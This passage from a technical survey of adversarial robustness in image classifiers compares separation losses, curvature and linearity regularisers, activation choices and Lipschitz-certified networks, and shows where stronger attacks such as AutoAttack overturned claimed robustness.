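where $D$ is a form of cosine distance and $\alpha$ is the required margin. The loss pulls the adversarial image towards its true class and pushes it away from the other one. With $\alpha=0.2$ and distances of 0.5 to the right class and 0.4 to the wrong one, the loss is 0.3. It reaches zero if training changes the distances to 0.2 and 0.5, for example.

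For $x_n$, Mao and colleagues use the closest image in the batch from another class, because a random one is usually too far away to affect training. They use cosine distance so that the network cannot satisfy the margin just by scaling up its vectors. A further penalty keeps the vectors short.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this raised accuracy under 20-step PGD with 20 restarts from 45.21% with adversarial training alone to 50.03%. With a single random start, even choosing $x_n$ at random from the images of other classes seemed to add 4.2 points, but with 20 restarts it added only 0.3.

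### What remained under AutoAttack

Croce and Hein tested all three defences on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in their 2020 study. The table compares the accuracy reported in the original papers with the accuracy Croce and Hein measured. It also gives the result of APGD with cross-entropy, the first attack in AutoAttack.

| Defence | Network | Clean | Claimed under attack | APGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
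|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and colleagues | ResNet-110 | 89.16% | 32.32% | 8.16% | 0.28% |
| Pang and colleagues | ResNet-110 | 93.52% | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% |
| Pang and colleagues, with adversarial training | ResNet-32 | 80.89% | 55.0% | 57.07% | 43.48% |
| Mao and colleagues, with adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.21% | 50.03% | 49.65% | 47.41% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.04% |

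The Mustafa model was probably not adversarially trained. The claimed 32.32% is close to the 32.6% that Mustafa and colleagues reported under BIM without adversarial training, and far from the 46.0% they reported with it. The result therefore doesn't show how well their loss works with adversarial training.

Mao and colleagues' result is directly comparable to the baseline because both use the same architecture. The triplet loss kept a modest advantage of 3.4 points under AutoAttack but lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points. TRADES reached 53.08% with the same architecture and almost the same perturbation budget.

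The table compares Pang and colleagues' adversarially trained model with a much larger network. Their own experiments allow a fairer comparison between two ResNet-32 networks that had the same adversarial training and differed only in the loss. Under 50-step PGD, the network with fixed centres scored 55.0% and the one with cross-entropy scored 53.9%. AutoAttack lowered the fixed-centre score by 11.5 points, but it usually lowered the scores of ordinary adversarially trained networks by only three to five. The fixed centres may therefore have made the network less robust, but this is an estimate because Croce and Hein did not test the cross-entropy version.

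### Two different evaluation failures

Mustafa and colleagues' evaluation failed largely because their PGD attack took too few steps. APGD uses the same cross-entropy loss but takes 100 steps and adjusts the step size. It reduced accuracy to 8.16%. The network had passed the checks for gradient masking because its gradients were usable.

Pang and colleagues ran PGD against their network for 200 steps and found about the same accuracy as with 50. The attack was weak because of the loss it optimised. APGD left 89.48% accuracy with cross-entropy but none with the targeted DLR loss, which does not depend on the scale of the scores. The untargeted DLR loss left 0.49%.

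Tramèr and colleagues traced the failure to the network's scores. The highest score was usually near 0 and the others near −200, a much larger gap than in a typical classifier. A gap of this size is expected if the scores are negative squared distances to the centres, because an image exactly at its own centre then scores 0 for the right class and $-14.9^2 \approx -222$ for each of the others. When the gap is this large, the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes.

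Dividing the scores by a large constant should restore the gradient, but this lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then dropped the scores altogether. For each wrong class $t$, they minimised the distance to its centre:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\|h(x+\delta)-\mu_t\|_2^2$$

The attack succeeds if it changes the label to any of the nine wrong classes. It reduced accuracy to less than 0.5% at a budget of 0.031.

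Pang and colleagues describe an adaptive evaluation of the defence, although Tramèr and colleagues state that it had none. Their targeted attack used nearly the same loss as the attack by Tramèr and colleagues. It minimised the distance to one wrong centre and left 26.6% accuracy on the ResNet-32. Trying every wrong class probably explains much of the difference, since an image may be easier to move towards some centres than others.

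Their untargeted attack maximised the distance to the image's own centre, and left accuracy at 24.8%. Maximising this distance can favour a move that doesn't change the label over one that does. With two classes, the centres lie at −10 and 10 on a line. Moving an image from −10 to −25 puts it 15 units from its own centre without changing its label, while moving it to 1 changes the label but puts it only 11 units away.

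Pang and colleagues also tried an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs at many random points. Accuracy fell from 57% to 37% as they increased the number of points from 128 to 8,192. They took this as a sign that the result was converging to the white-box PGD result and that the robustness was real. But agreement between two attacks is weak evidence of robustness when much stronger attacks may be available. Square Attack, which also needs no gradients, reduced the ResNet-110's accuracy to 35.82%.

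### Why separation was not enough

The guaranteed radius around an image is $(b-a)/(2L)$, where $a$ is now the distance from the image's representation to its own class centre and $b$ is the distance to the nearest other centre. Pulling each class towards its centre reduces $a$ and pushing the classes apart increases $b$, but neither limits the stretching factor $L$.

Stretching the latent space can even lower the Prototype Conformity Loss. In the earlier example, doubling every latent vector and prototype lowers the loss from −13 to −26, but the radius stays the same because both $b-a$ and $L$ also double. Weight decay and the other loss terms may limit this stretching in practice, but the loss itself has no lower limit.

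Pang and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the centres, so the network cannot increase $b$ by scaling, though it can still stretch the space between the classes. An image at its class centre has to move 7.45 units in latent space, half the distance between centres, before its label changes. In their experiments, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed to change the input by an average l2 distance of only 0.17 to fool the network. The network would have to amplify a change of that size by a factor of at least $7.45/0.17\approx 44$ to change the label of an image at its centre.

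An even smaller change, 0.07, was enough to fool the network trained with cross-entropy, so the fixed centres may have helped a little. But adding adversarial training, with the same centres, raised the average change needed from 0.17 to between 0.73 and 0.85. Since the centres were no further apart, adversarial training must have reduced the stretching, unless it also brought clean test images much closer to their centres. That is unlikely, because clean accuracy fell by about ten points.

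The triplet loss acts on adversarial images. It pulls $h(x')$ towards the true class, which penalises the movement that the attack caused. The prototype and centre losses, used without adversarial training, only determine where clean training images go.

### Newer methods

Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, first released in September 2025, control the separation layer by layer. They train the first layer, freeze it, then train the second, and so on. At each layer, part of the loss is

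$$\left|\frac{d_F}{d_B}-\alpha\right|$$

where $d_F$ is the squared distance between images of different classes, $d_B$ is the squared distance between images of the same class, and $\alpha$ is a target slightly above 1. If the average squared distances are 11 and 10 and the target is 1.1, the penalty is zero. If $d_F$ rises to 20, the penalty is 0.9, so the loss discourages excessive separation as well as too little. It also uses a ratio, which the network cannot improve by scaling up its vectors.

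The second part of the loss is cross-entropy, computed through a temporary last layer with random, frozen weights. Ren and colleagues trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers on MNIST and a greyscale version of CIFAR-10. These networks had similar accuracy on clean images to ordinarily trained ones, and their accuracy fell more slowly under FGSM and random noise, especially when the deeper layers were used for classification.

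FGSM and random noise are too weak to establish robustness, and neither is an adaptive attack. Pixels in these experiments range from −1 to 1, so a given perturbation budget is effectively half as large as on the usual scale from 0 to 1. The trained network is differentiable, so it could be tested with PGD or AutoAttack. Its hidden units use tanh, which flattens out for large inputs, so such a test should also check for vanishing gradients.

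Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, give each class its own block of units in a layer and penalise activity elsewhere. If $O_y$ is the set of units that do not belong to class $y$, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{|O_y|}\sum_{j\in O_y}h_j^2$$

Suppose a layer has four units, the first two for cats and the last two for dogs. A cat with activations 3, 1, 0.5 and 0 has a penalty of $(0.25+0)/2=0.125$, the mean square of the dog units' activations. If training brings the penalty close to zero, the activation vectors of different classes become nearly perpendicular.

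The method worked very well when training labels were wrong. With random labels on 90% of the CIFAR-100 training images, a simple classifier on the network's representations reached 74.2% accuracy, compared with 52.7% after ordinary training. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the method also improved accuracy under random noise and FGSM, but it did about as well as the baseline under 20-step PGD. Samanta and colleagues conclude that the geometry does not change the network's local curvature in a way that resists iterative attacks.

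Their main experiments include no adaptive attack, but none is needed to reject a claim of adversarial robustness when standard PGD already removes the advantage. They also derive what they call certified robustness, with the radius

$$\tau=\min_{k\neq y}\frac{w_y\cdot h}{\|w_y-w_k\|_2}$$

where $h$ is now the image's representation and $w_k$ is the weight vector for class $k$ in the last layer. This is a radius in latent space. To get a guarantee for the pixels, a defender would have to divide it by the Lipschitz constant of all the earlier layers, which the method does not control.

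### Neural collapse

Ordinary training can produce almost the same arrangement as Pang and colleagues' fixed centres. If training continues after the network has learned to classify nearly all its training images correctly, a set of regularities called neural collapse tends to appear. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) describes its four parts:

1. The representations of each class shrink towards their mean.
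2. The class means become evenly spaced around the overall mean, all at the same distance from it. This shape is called a simplex.
3. The weights of the last layer line up with the class means.
4. The network's prediction becomes the class with the nearest mean.

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, gave a reason to consider this simplex arrangement ideal. It minimises the probability of misclassification when each representation is its class mean plus random noise close to zero. Early work also suggested that neural collapse helps against adversarial attacks.

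The derivation assumes small random noise in latent space, so it does not support that suggestion. An attacker chooses the perturbation, and the network amplifies it before it reaches the last layer. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) found that gradient attacks destroyed the simplex in networks with standard training. The adversarial images neither clustered tightly nor had evenly spaced class means. After adversarial training, the simplex remained intact under the same attacks.

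A simplex on clean images therefore does not predict robustness, since both vulnerable and robust networks can have one. A simplex that persists under attack does correlate with robustness, but this is nearly true by definition, because a network that picks the nearest class mean will correctly classify adversarial images that stay near the mean of their true class.

To test whether the arrangement causes robustness, researchers have to impose it and measure accuracy under a strong attack. Pang and colleagues' loss imposes evenly spaced class centres, but without adversarial training, accuracy fell to 0% under AutoAttack. Tight, evenly spaced classes are therefore not enough for robustness, though they may still help a network whose stretching is already limited. The triplet loss offers some support for this, but it changes both the separation and the response to attacks, so its 3.4-point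 gain cannot be credited to separation alone. *3D-ANC* (2025) also tries to improve robustness by spacing class centres evenly, in networks that recognise 3D shapes from sets of points.

### Measuring geometry under attack

Other measures use adversarial images instead of clean ones. Mao and colleagues took the adversarial images that a network misclassified, measured their average distance to real images of the class the network had assigned them, and divided it by the average distance between real images of that class. A ratio above 1 means the adversarial images lie outside the bulk of the wrong class, which should make them easier to correct or detect.

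The comparison covers three methods, including logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar scores to an image and its adversarial version. Each cell in the table gives the ratio, then accuracy under PGD with 20 restarts.

| Dataset and budget | Adversarial training | Logit pairing | Triplet loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.308, 93.87% | 1.394, 94.93% | 1.847, 96.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.053, 45.21% | 1.038, 45.98% | 1.093, 50.03% |
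| Tiny-ImageNet, 8/255 | 0.995, 19.25% | 0.991, 19.76% | 0.994, 20.47% |

The ratio is at best a rough guide to robustness. On MNIST, the methods rank in the same order by ratio and by accuracy. On CIFAR-10, logit pairing has the lowest ratio but not the lowest accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, adversarial training has the highest ratio and the lowest accuracy, though the differences are very small.

Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne reported a clearer conflict from 48 small fully connected networks trained on MNIST. Three had standard training, and the other 45 each trained against one of three single-step attacks at one of five budgets. The main measure was displacement, which is the average distance an attack moves a representation divided by the typical distance between two clean images in the same network. A second measure was the share of attacked images whose clean version was still among their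 ten nearest neighbours. They computed both measures after compressing the representations to three dimensions.

The networks trained on the attack labelled "l-infinity" lost the least accuracy when each network was tested against the attack it had trained on. But across the three attacks, their representations moved the most at the three larger budgets. At the largest budget, only 30% of the attacked images still had their clean version among their ten nearest neighbours.

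The conflict arises mostly because the attacks differed in strength. FGSM changes every pixel by the full budget. The attack labelled "l-infinity" divides the gradient by its largest entry, so only the pixel with the steepest gradient changes by the full amount. At the same nominal budget, a standard network's accuracy fell 23 points under FGSM but only 5.5 under the other attack. Networks trained and tested on the weaker attack therefore had an easier test.

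When the networks face the same attack, the conflict disappears in the paper's figures for FGSM at the largest budget:

| Training | Accuracy lost | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86 points | 0.414 |
| On the attack labelled "l-infinity" | 72 points | 0.300 |
| On FGSM | 33 points | 0.206 |

Here, networks whose representations moved less also lost less accuracy. The relationship is not proportional. Training on the weaker attack reduced displacement more than half as much as FGSM training did, but reduced accuracy loss only about a quarter as much. The margin inequality would suggest this, because displacement does not measure how close the image was to the boundary.

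Ismalej and colleagues recommend reporting geometry alongside accuracy, and note that the results cover only small networks, MNIST and single-step attacks. The measured displacement also depends on the attack. If gradient masking prevents an attack from finding a damaging perturbation, the representations may hardly move and the network will look stable. A defender would need the same strong, adaptive attacks to measure displacement reliably as to measure robust accuracy.

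## Training that smooths the map from input to output

Adversarial training makes representations move less under attack, but running an attack on every batch of images is slow. Smoothing penalties are meant to produce a similar effect with less computation. They limit how steeply or unevenly the loss rises around each training image, without constraining how the network arranges its representations.

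### What each penalty controls

Let $\ell(x)$ be the loss on input $x$ with its true label. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \delta^{\top}\nabla\ell(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Ordinary training reduces $\ell(x)$. A Jacobian penalty reduces the gradient term, and curvature regularisation (CURE) reduces the term with $H$. Local linearity regularisation (LLR) penalises any departure from a straight line within the perturbation budget, usually together with the gradient term.

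A one-dimensional example shows how curvature can reduce the step an attacker needs. Suppose a two-class network gives an image's true label a probability of 75%, so the loss is $-\ln 0.75 \approx 0.29$. The prediction changes when that probability falls below 50%, at a loss of about 0.69, so the attacker has to raise the loss by 0.4. With a gradient of 1 and no curvature, this takes a step of 0.4. With the same gradient and a curvature of 10, a step of $r$ raises the loss by $r + 5r^2$, so a step of 0.2 is enough, with the gradient and the curvature each contributing half of the rise.

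Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, derived the general version. If the attacker needs to raise the loss by $c$, and $\nu$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H$ (the curvature in the most curved direction), the smallest successful l2 perturbation has a length of at least

$$\frac{\|\nabla\ell\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|\nabla\ell\|^2}}-1\right)$$

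With the numbers above, this is $(\sqrt{9}-1)/10 = 0.2$. The formula treats the second-order approximation as exact, so it is not a certificate.

The Jacobian $J$ contains the derivative of every class score with respect to every pixel value. Adding the penalty $\lambda\|J\|_F^2$, a weight times the sum of the squared entries of $J$, to the training loss limits how much small changes to a training image can change the class scores. Computing $J$ exactly takes one backward pass per class. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), which concerns explanations of predictions, describes the penalty as effective but computationally demanding.

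Penalising the gradient of the loss takes less computation but is less reliable. This gradient equals $J^{\top}(p-y)$, where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the true class and zeros elsewhere. A network can make the gradient tiny by becoming very confident in the true class, even if $J$ stays large. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noted that earlier gradient penalties had either not produced significant robustness on complex datasets or not been thoroughly tested.

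### Curvature regularisation

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated the eigenvalues of $H$ for CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks before and after a few extra epochs of training on adversarial examples. The extra training greatly reduced the curvature. To test whether low curvature was a cause of robustness or a side effect of adversarial training, they developed CURE, which trains for low curvature directly, without adversarial examples.

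For a CIFAR-10 image, $H$ has about 9.4 million entries. CURE avoids computing them by comparing the gradient at two points:

$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)}{h}$$

Here $z$ is the direction of the step and $h$ is its length. In the one-dimensional example, the gradient is 1 at $x$ and 2 after a step of 0.1, which gives a curvature of $(2-1)/0.1 = 10$. The step should not be too small. In a ReLU network, the class scores are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, even if the slope changes sharply nearby.

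The penalty is $\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\|^2$, the squared change in the loss gradient after a small step $h$ along $z$, where $z$ follows the sign of the gradient. Penalising this one direction works because only a few eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian with respect to the input are large, and the gradient points close to the direction of highest curvature. On CIFAR-10, the cosine between the gradient and that direction was 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

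Training on FGSM examples takes a step in the same direction as CURE but often fails to produce robustness. It only lowers the loss at the end of the step, while CURE keeps the gradient from changing along the step.

Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, a ResNet-18 fine-tuned with CURE kept 36.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. For a larger WideResNet, the figures were 41.4% and 45.8%. Computing CURE's penalty takes two backward passes, compared with about ten for a strong attack, and fine-tuning lasted only 20 epochs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that the remaining gap might come from higher-order effects or poorly chosen settings.

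### Local linearity regularisation

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured how far the loss departs from a straight line anywhere within the budget:

$$\gamma(\epsilon,x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^{\top}\nabla\ell(x)\big|$$

They proved that a perturbation $\delta$ within the budget $\epsilon$ can change the loss by at most $|\delta^{\top}\nabla\ell(x)| + \gamma(\epsilon,x)$. In the one-dimensional example with a budget of 0.2, $\gamma$ is $5\times0.2^2 = 0.2$, so the bound is $0.2+0.2 = 0.4$, which equals the actual rise in the loss.

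LLR minimises

$$\ell(x) + \lambda\,\gamma(\epsilon,x) + \mu\,\big|\delta_*^{\top}\nabla\ell(x)\big|$$

where $\delta_*$ is the perturbation with the largest departure from the line. The method searches for $\delta_*$ by projected gradient steps, as PGD does, but it maximises the departure instead of the loss.

This search needs fewer steps than adversarial training. Qin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks adversarially with different numbers of PGD steps. With one or two steps, the networks had 0% accuracy under a strong attack, and $\gamma$ was around 10. The networks had learned a jagged loss surface on which a two-step attack made no progress. With four steps, $\gamma$ fell to around 0.1 and accuracy rose to 45.9%. LLR with two steps reached 44.5% using the $\gamma$ penalty alone, because a jagged surface increases that penalty.

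On ImageNet, LLR used two steps where adversarial training used 30, and it trained in 7 hours instead of 36 on 128 TPU cores. At a budget of 4/255, LLR kept 47.0% accuracy on 1,000 test images, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. LLR was also 3.5 points more accurate on clean images. At 16/255, both methods kept about 6%, and LLR's clean accuracy was 13 points lower than adversarial training's.

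The ImageNet results are less certain than those on CIFAR-10. Qin and colleagues did not run their strongest attack on ImageNet, because it tries every wrong class in turn and there are 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10, that attack lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained networks by up to 5.5 points more than the attack they used on ImageNet.

### Results under AutoAttack

Croce and Hein tested two CURE networks and one LLR network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

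| Model | Clean | Claimed under attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 80.41% | 36.3% | 36.65% | 33.70% | 43.46% | 33.70% |
| CURE, WideResNet | 83.11% | 41.4% | 41.72% | 38.50% | 47.69% | 38.50% |
| LLR, WideResNet | 86.28% | 52.81% | 55.70% | 52.85% | 60.01% | 52.84% |

LLR was the only one of the 49 models whose claim held up. Its original evaluation used more computation than AutoAttack, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. It also maximised the difference between a wrong class's score and the true class's, separately for each wrong class, which avoids the weaknesses of cross-entropy.

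The robust accuracy figures claimed for CURE fell by just under three points, about as much as the figure for Mądry and colleagues' network. The targeted DLR loss accounted for the whole decrease, since APGD with cross-entropy almost exactly reproduced the original PGD results.

CURE's larger network is 5.5 points less robust than Mądry and colleagues' network. LLR beats that network by almost nine points, but part of this gain comes from newer training settings. Qin and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training several methods on the same architecture. Under their strongest attack, LLR's accuracy was 52.81%, compared with 50.84% for the best version of TRADES, 49.79% for the best version of adversarial training and 45.51% for CURE. LLR does slightly better than adversarial training with less computation, but the two are closely related, since LLR also searches within the perturbation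 budget for the worst perturbation of every training image.

### Telling smoothness from masked gradients

A flat loss surface can mask gradients, as a jagged one can, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues themselves warned that small gradients may give a false sense of robustness.

Suppose a two-class network's logit for the correct class exceeds the other by 200, and an l-infinity perturbation of size $s$ can reduce this lead by $10{,}000\,s$. The label changes at $s=0.02$, well within a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). But at the original image, the lead is so large that the gradient and curvature of the cross-entropy loss round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so a gradient penalty and CURE's curvature penalty could both be zero there. The loss stays flat almost up to the boundary and then rises steeply.

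LLR's definition covers this case. At $s=0.03$, the wrong class leads by 100, so the loss is about 100 where the straight line predicts zero, and $\gamma$ is at least 100. But LLR has to find this point by following gradients, so on a completely flat region it may miss the point, just as a gradient-based attack may.

Several tests distinguish a truly robust network from one like this:

1. **Attack the scores.** The lead in the example falls at a constant rate, so an attack that minimises it has a useful gradient. Replacing cross-entropy with targeted DLR cost LLR 2.9 points and CURE about three. It cost Pang and colleagues' fixed-centre network all of its apparent robustness.
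2. **Use an attack without gradients.** Square Attack was weaker than APGD on all three networks in the table. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs. It left CURE's WideResNet with 44.5% accuracy, more than PGD did, and found a clearly stronger perturbation for only a few images.
3. **Add steps.** Raising PGD from 20 to 100 steps lowered the same network's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%.
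4. **Measure $\gamma$ with a longer search than training used.** Qin and colleagues used 50 steps. With two-step training, $\gamma$ stayed much lower for LLR than for adversarial training.

On a truly smooth network, a single-step attack also works nearly as well as a multi-step one. At a budget of 4/255, single-step FGSM left an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 38.0% accuracy and 20-step PGD left it with 0.2%. After adversarial fine-tuning, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. The gap narrowed because the gradient at the original input remained a good approximation of how the loss changed across the whole budget.

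### Distances between predictions

Fisher–Rao regularisation measures how far a perturbation moves the predicted probabilities. The Fisher–Rao distance between two sets of class probabilities $p$ and $q$ is

$$d(p,q) = 2\arccos\sum_i\sqrt{p_i\,q_i}$$

This is a geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path between $p$ and $q$ on the curved surface of all possible sets of probabilities. It gives more weight to changes near certainty. With two classes, a fall in the true class's probability from 99% to 59% has a length of 1.19, while a fall from 70% to 30% has a length of 0.82.

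For a small perturbation, the squared distance is approximately $\delta^{\top}G\,\delta$, where

$$G = J^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-p\,p^{\top}\big)J$$

is the Fisher information matrix. Qin and colleagues used the same matrix to approximate the curvature of the loss. With it, they showed that a small $\gamma$ also keeps the gradient term small, provided the approximation is good and the network gives the true class a reasonable probability. This explains why the $\gamma$ penalty can work alone, although adding the gradient term helped on ImageNet.

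A network can shrink a penalty on $G$ at the training images by becoming more confident, without stretching the input any less, just as it can shrink a penalty on the loss gradient. With two classes, the middle factor of $G$ scales with $p(1-p)$, which falls about 250-fold, from 0.25 at a probability of 50% to 0.001 at 99.9%.

Comparing the predictions at $x$ and at an adversarial example avoids this problem, but it requires running an attack during training. The method then closely resembles TRADES, which measures the same difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For small differences, that divergence is about half the squared Fisher–Rao distance.

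*Geometric flow regularization in latent spaces for smooth dynamics* (Gracyk, 2025) also controls geodesics, but in the latent space itself, for networks that predict how physical systems change over time. With moderate noise on every input point, four versions of the method had average relative errors between 0.48 and 0.59, compared with 0.77 for the baseline. The errors varied widely between samples, and the noise was random, so these results are not evidence of resistance to an attacker.

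### Smoother activation functions

A defender can also smooth the network's activation functions. ReLU has a corner at zero, and Qin and colleagues replaced it with softplus, $\ln(1+e^x)$, which rounds the corner off. Under their strongest attack, this raised the accuracy of adversarial training from 46.89% to 49.79% but lowered that of TRADES from 50.84% to 50.53%.

Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied the sharpness of the corner systematically. One of their functions is

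$$\sigma(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-\alpha x}}$$

Its second derivative peaks at $\alpha/2$. With $\alpha=1$ it is Swish, a common activation function, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches ReLU. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with DAJAT, a form of adversarial training, and tested them with AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Activation function | Largest second derivative | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
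|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| Swish, $\alpha=1$ | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| Swish, $\alpha=14$ | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |
| Softplus, sharpened | 7 | 86.65% | 54.57% |

Robustness was highest when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. The same range worked best with two other forms of adversarial training, with a larger network and on CIFAR-100. The clearest evidence comes from two versions of Swish that differ only in $\alpha$, of which the sharper was 6.7 points more robust. Making every component as smooth as possible is therefore a poor strategy. Yu and colleagues argue that too little curvature makes the network nearly linear and limits what it can learn.

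The exact range is less certain. Yu and colleagues trained each setting only once. ELU has a larger second derivative than GELU but was 8.6 points less robust, so other properties of the function matter too. The second derivative of ordinary softplus peaks at 0.25, far below the recommended range, yet softplus improved adversarial training in Qin and colleagues' experiments.

Yu and colleagues' explanation also concerns a different kind of curvature from CURE's. They measured second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, in networks without adversarial training, and found the lowest values in the same range of 4 to 10. Flatness in the weights may help a network generalise, but it does not limit the effect of changes to the pixels.

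### Lipschitz constraints

The penalties above act around training images and guarantee nothing about a new input, whereas a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant applies to every input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build such a bound from the layers. The constant of a linear layer in l2 is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix $W$ can stretch a vector. ReLU has a constant of 1, and the network's constant is at most the product of the constants of all its layers. This bound is about 2.6 for ten layers with a constant of 1.1 each, and 1,024 if each constant is 2.

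Parseval networks, from 2017, add a penalty for each weight matrix:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^{\top}W-I\|_F^2$$

The penalty is zero when $W$ is orthogonal, meaning that $W$ preserves all distances, as a rotation does. Reaching zero after every weight update would take too long, so training makes only a few corrections after each one, which leaves the matrices close to orthogonal. The layers' Lipschitz constants may then exceed 1, so the method gives no strict guarantee. In Lassance's thesis, Parseval training barely helped against PGD.

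Current 1-Lipschitz networks enforce the constraint exactly, at least in theory. Some compute each weight matrix from unconstrained parameters by a formula that always produces a valid matrix, and others move the weights only along the set of orthogonal matrices. If the highest class score leads by $M$ and the network's constant is $L$, no l2 perturbation shorter than

$$\frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can change the label. A lead of 0.5 with $L=1$ gives a radius of 0.35, at the cost of a single run of the network. For one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues show an ordinary network whose lead of 10.2 disappears within a distance of about 0.07, while a 1-Lipschitz network guarantees a radius of 0.24.

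*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to two billion parameters. It avoids layers that shrink distances, because shrinking also reduces the lead. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson proved that, if the image wraps around at the edges, the only single-channel convolutions that preserve all distances are those that shift the image, with or without flipping its sign. LipNeXt therefore combines shifts with orthogonal matrices that mix the channels. For some units it also takes the absolute value, which sends 3 and −3 to the same number. The network needs this step because a map that preserved every distance could not bring images of the same class together.

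These are the certified accuracies of the largest CIFAR models, which Hu and colleagues trained with additional synthetic images:

| Dataset | Clean | l2 radius 36/255 | l2 radius 72/255 | l2 radius 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |

On ImageNet, one model had 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. Another, trained for a radius of 1, had 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy.

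These radii are much smaller than the usual l-infinity budget. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation of 8/255 in l-infinity can have an l2 length about 12 times 36/255. If every colour value changes by the same amount, a certificate at 36/255 covers only changes of less than one intensity level out of 255. Adversarial training still gives higher measured accuracy. The five CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at an l2 budget of 0.5 kept between 66% and 73% under AutoAttack, compared with LipNeXt's certified 55.8% at 0.42. However, if the certificate is correct, no future attack can reduce the certified figure.

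Software can break that condition. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that found exploitable flaws in the reference code of GloRo, an earlier certified method. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58 even though adversarial examples existed within that radius. A common way of estimating the spectral norm also approaches the true value from below, so a program that stops early underestimates $L$ and reports a radius that is too large. LipNeXt trains with low-precision arithmetic to save computation, so whether its constant is valid depends on rounding errors throughout the process.

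Standard attention layers, which most large models now use, have no finite Lipschitz constant, because the input also determines the weights that multiply it. Researchers have proposed replacements that have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.
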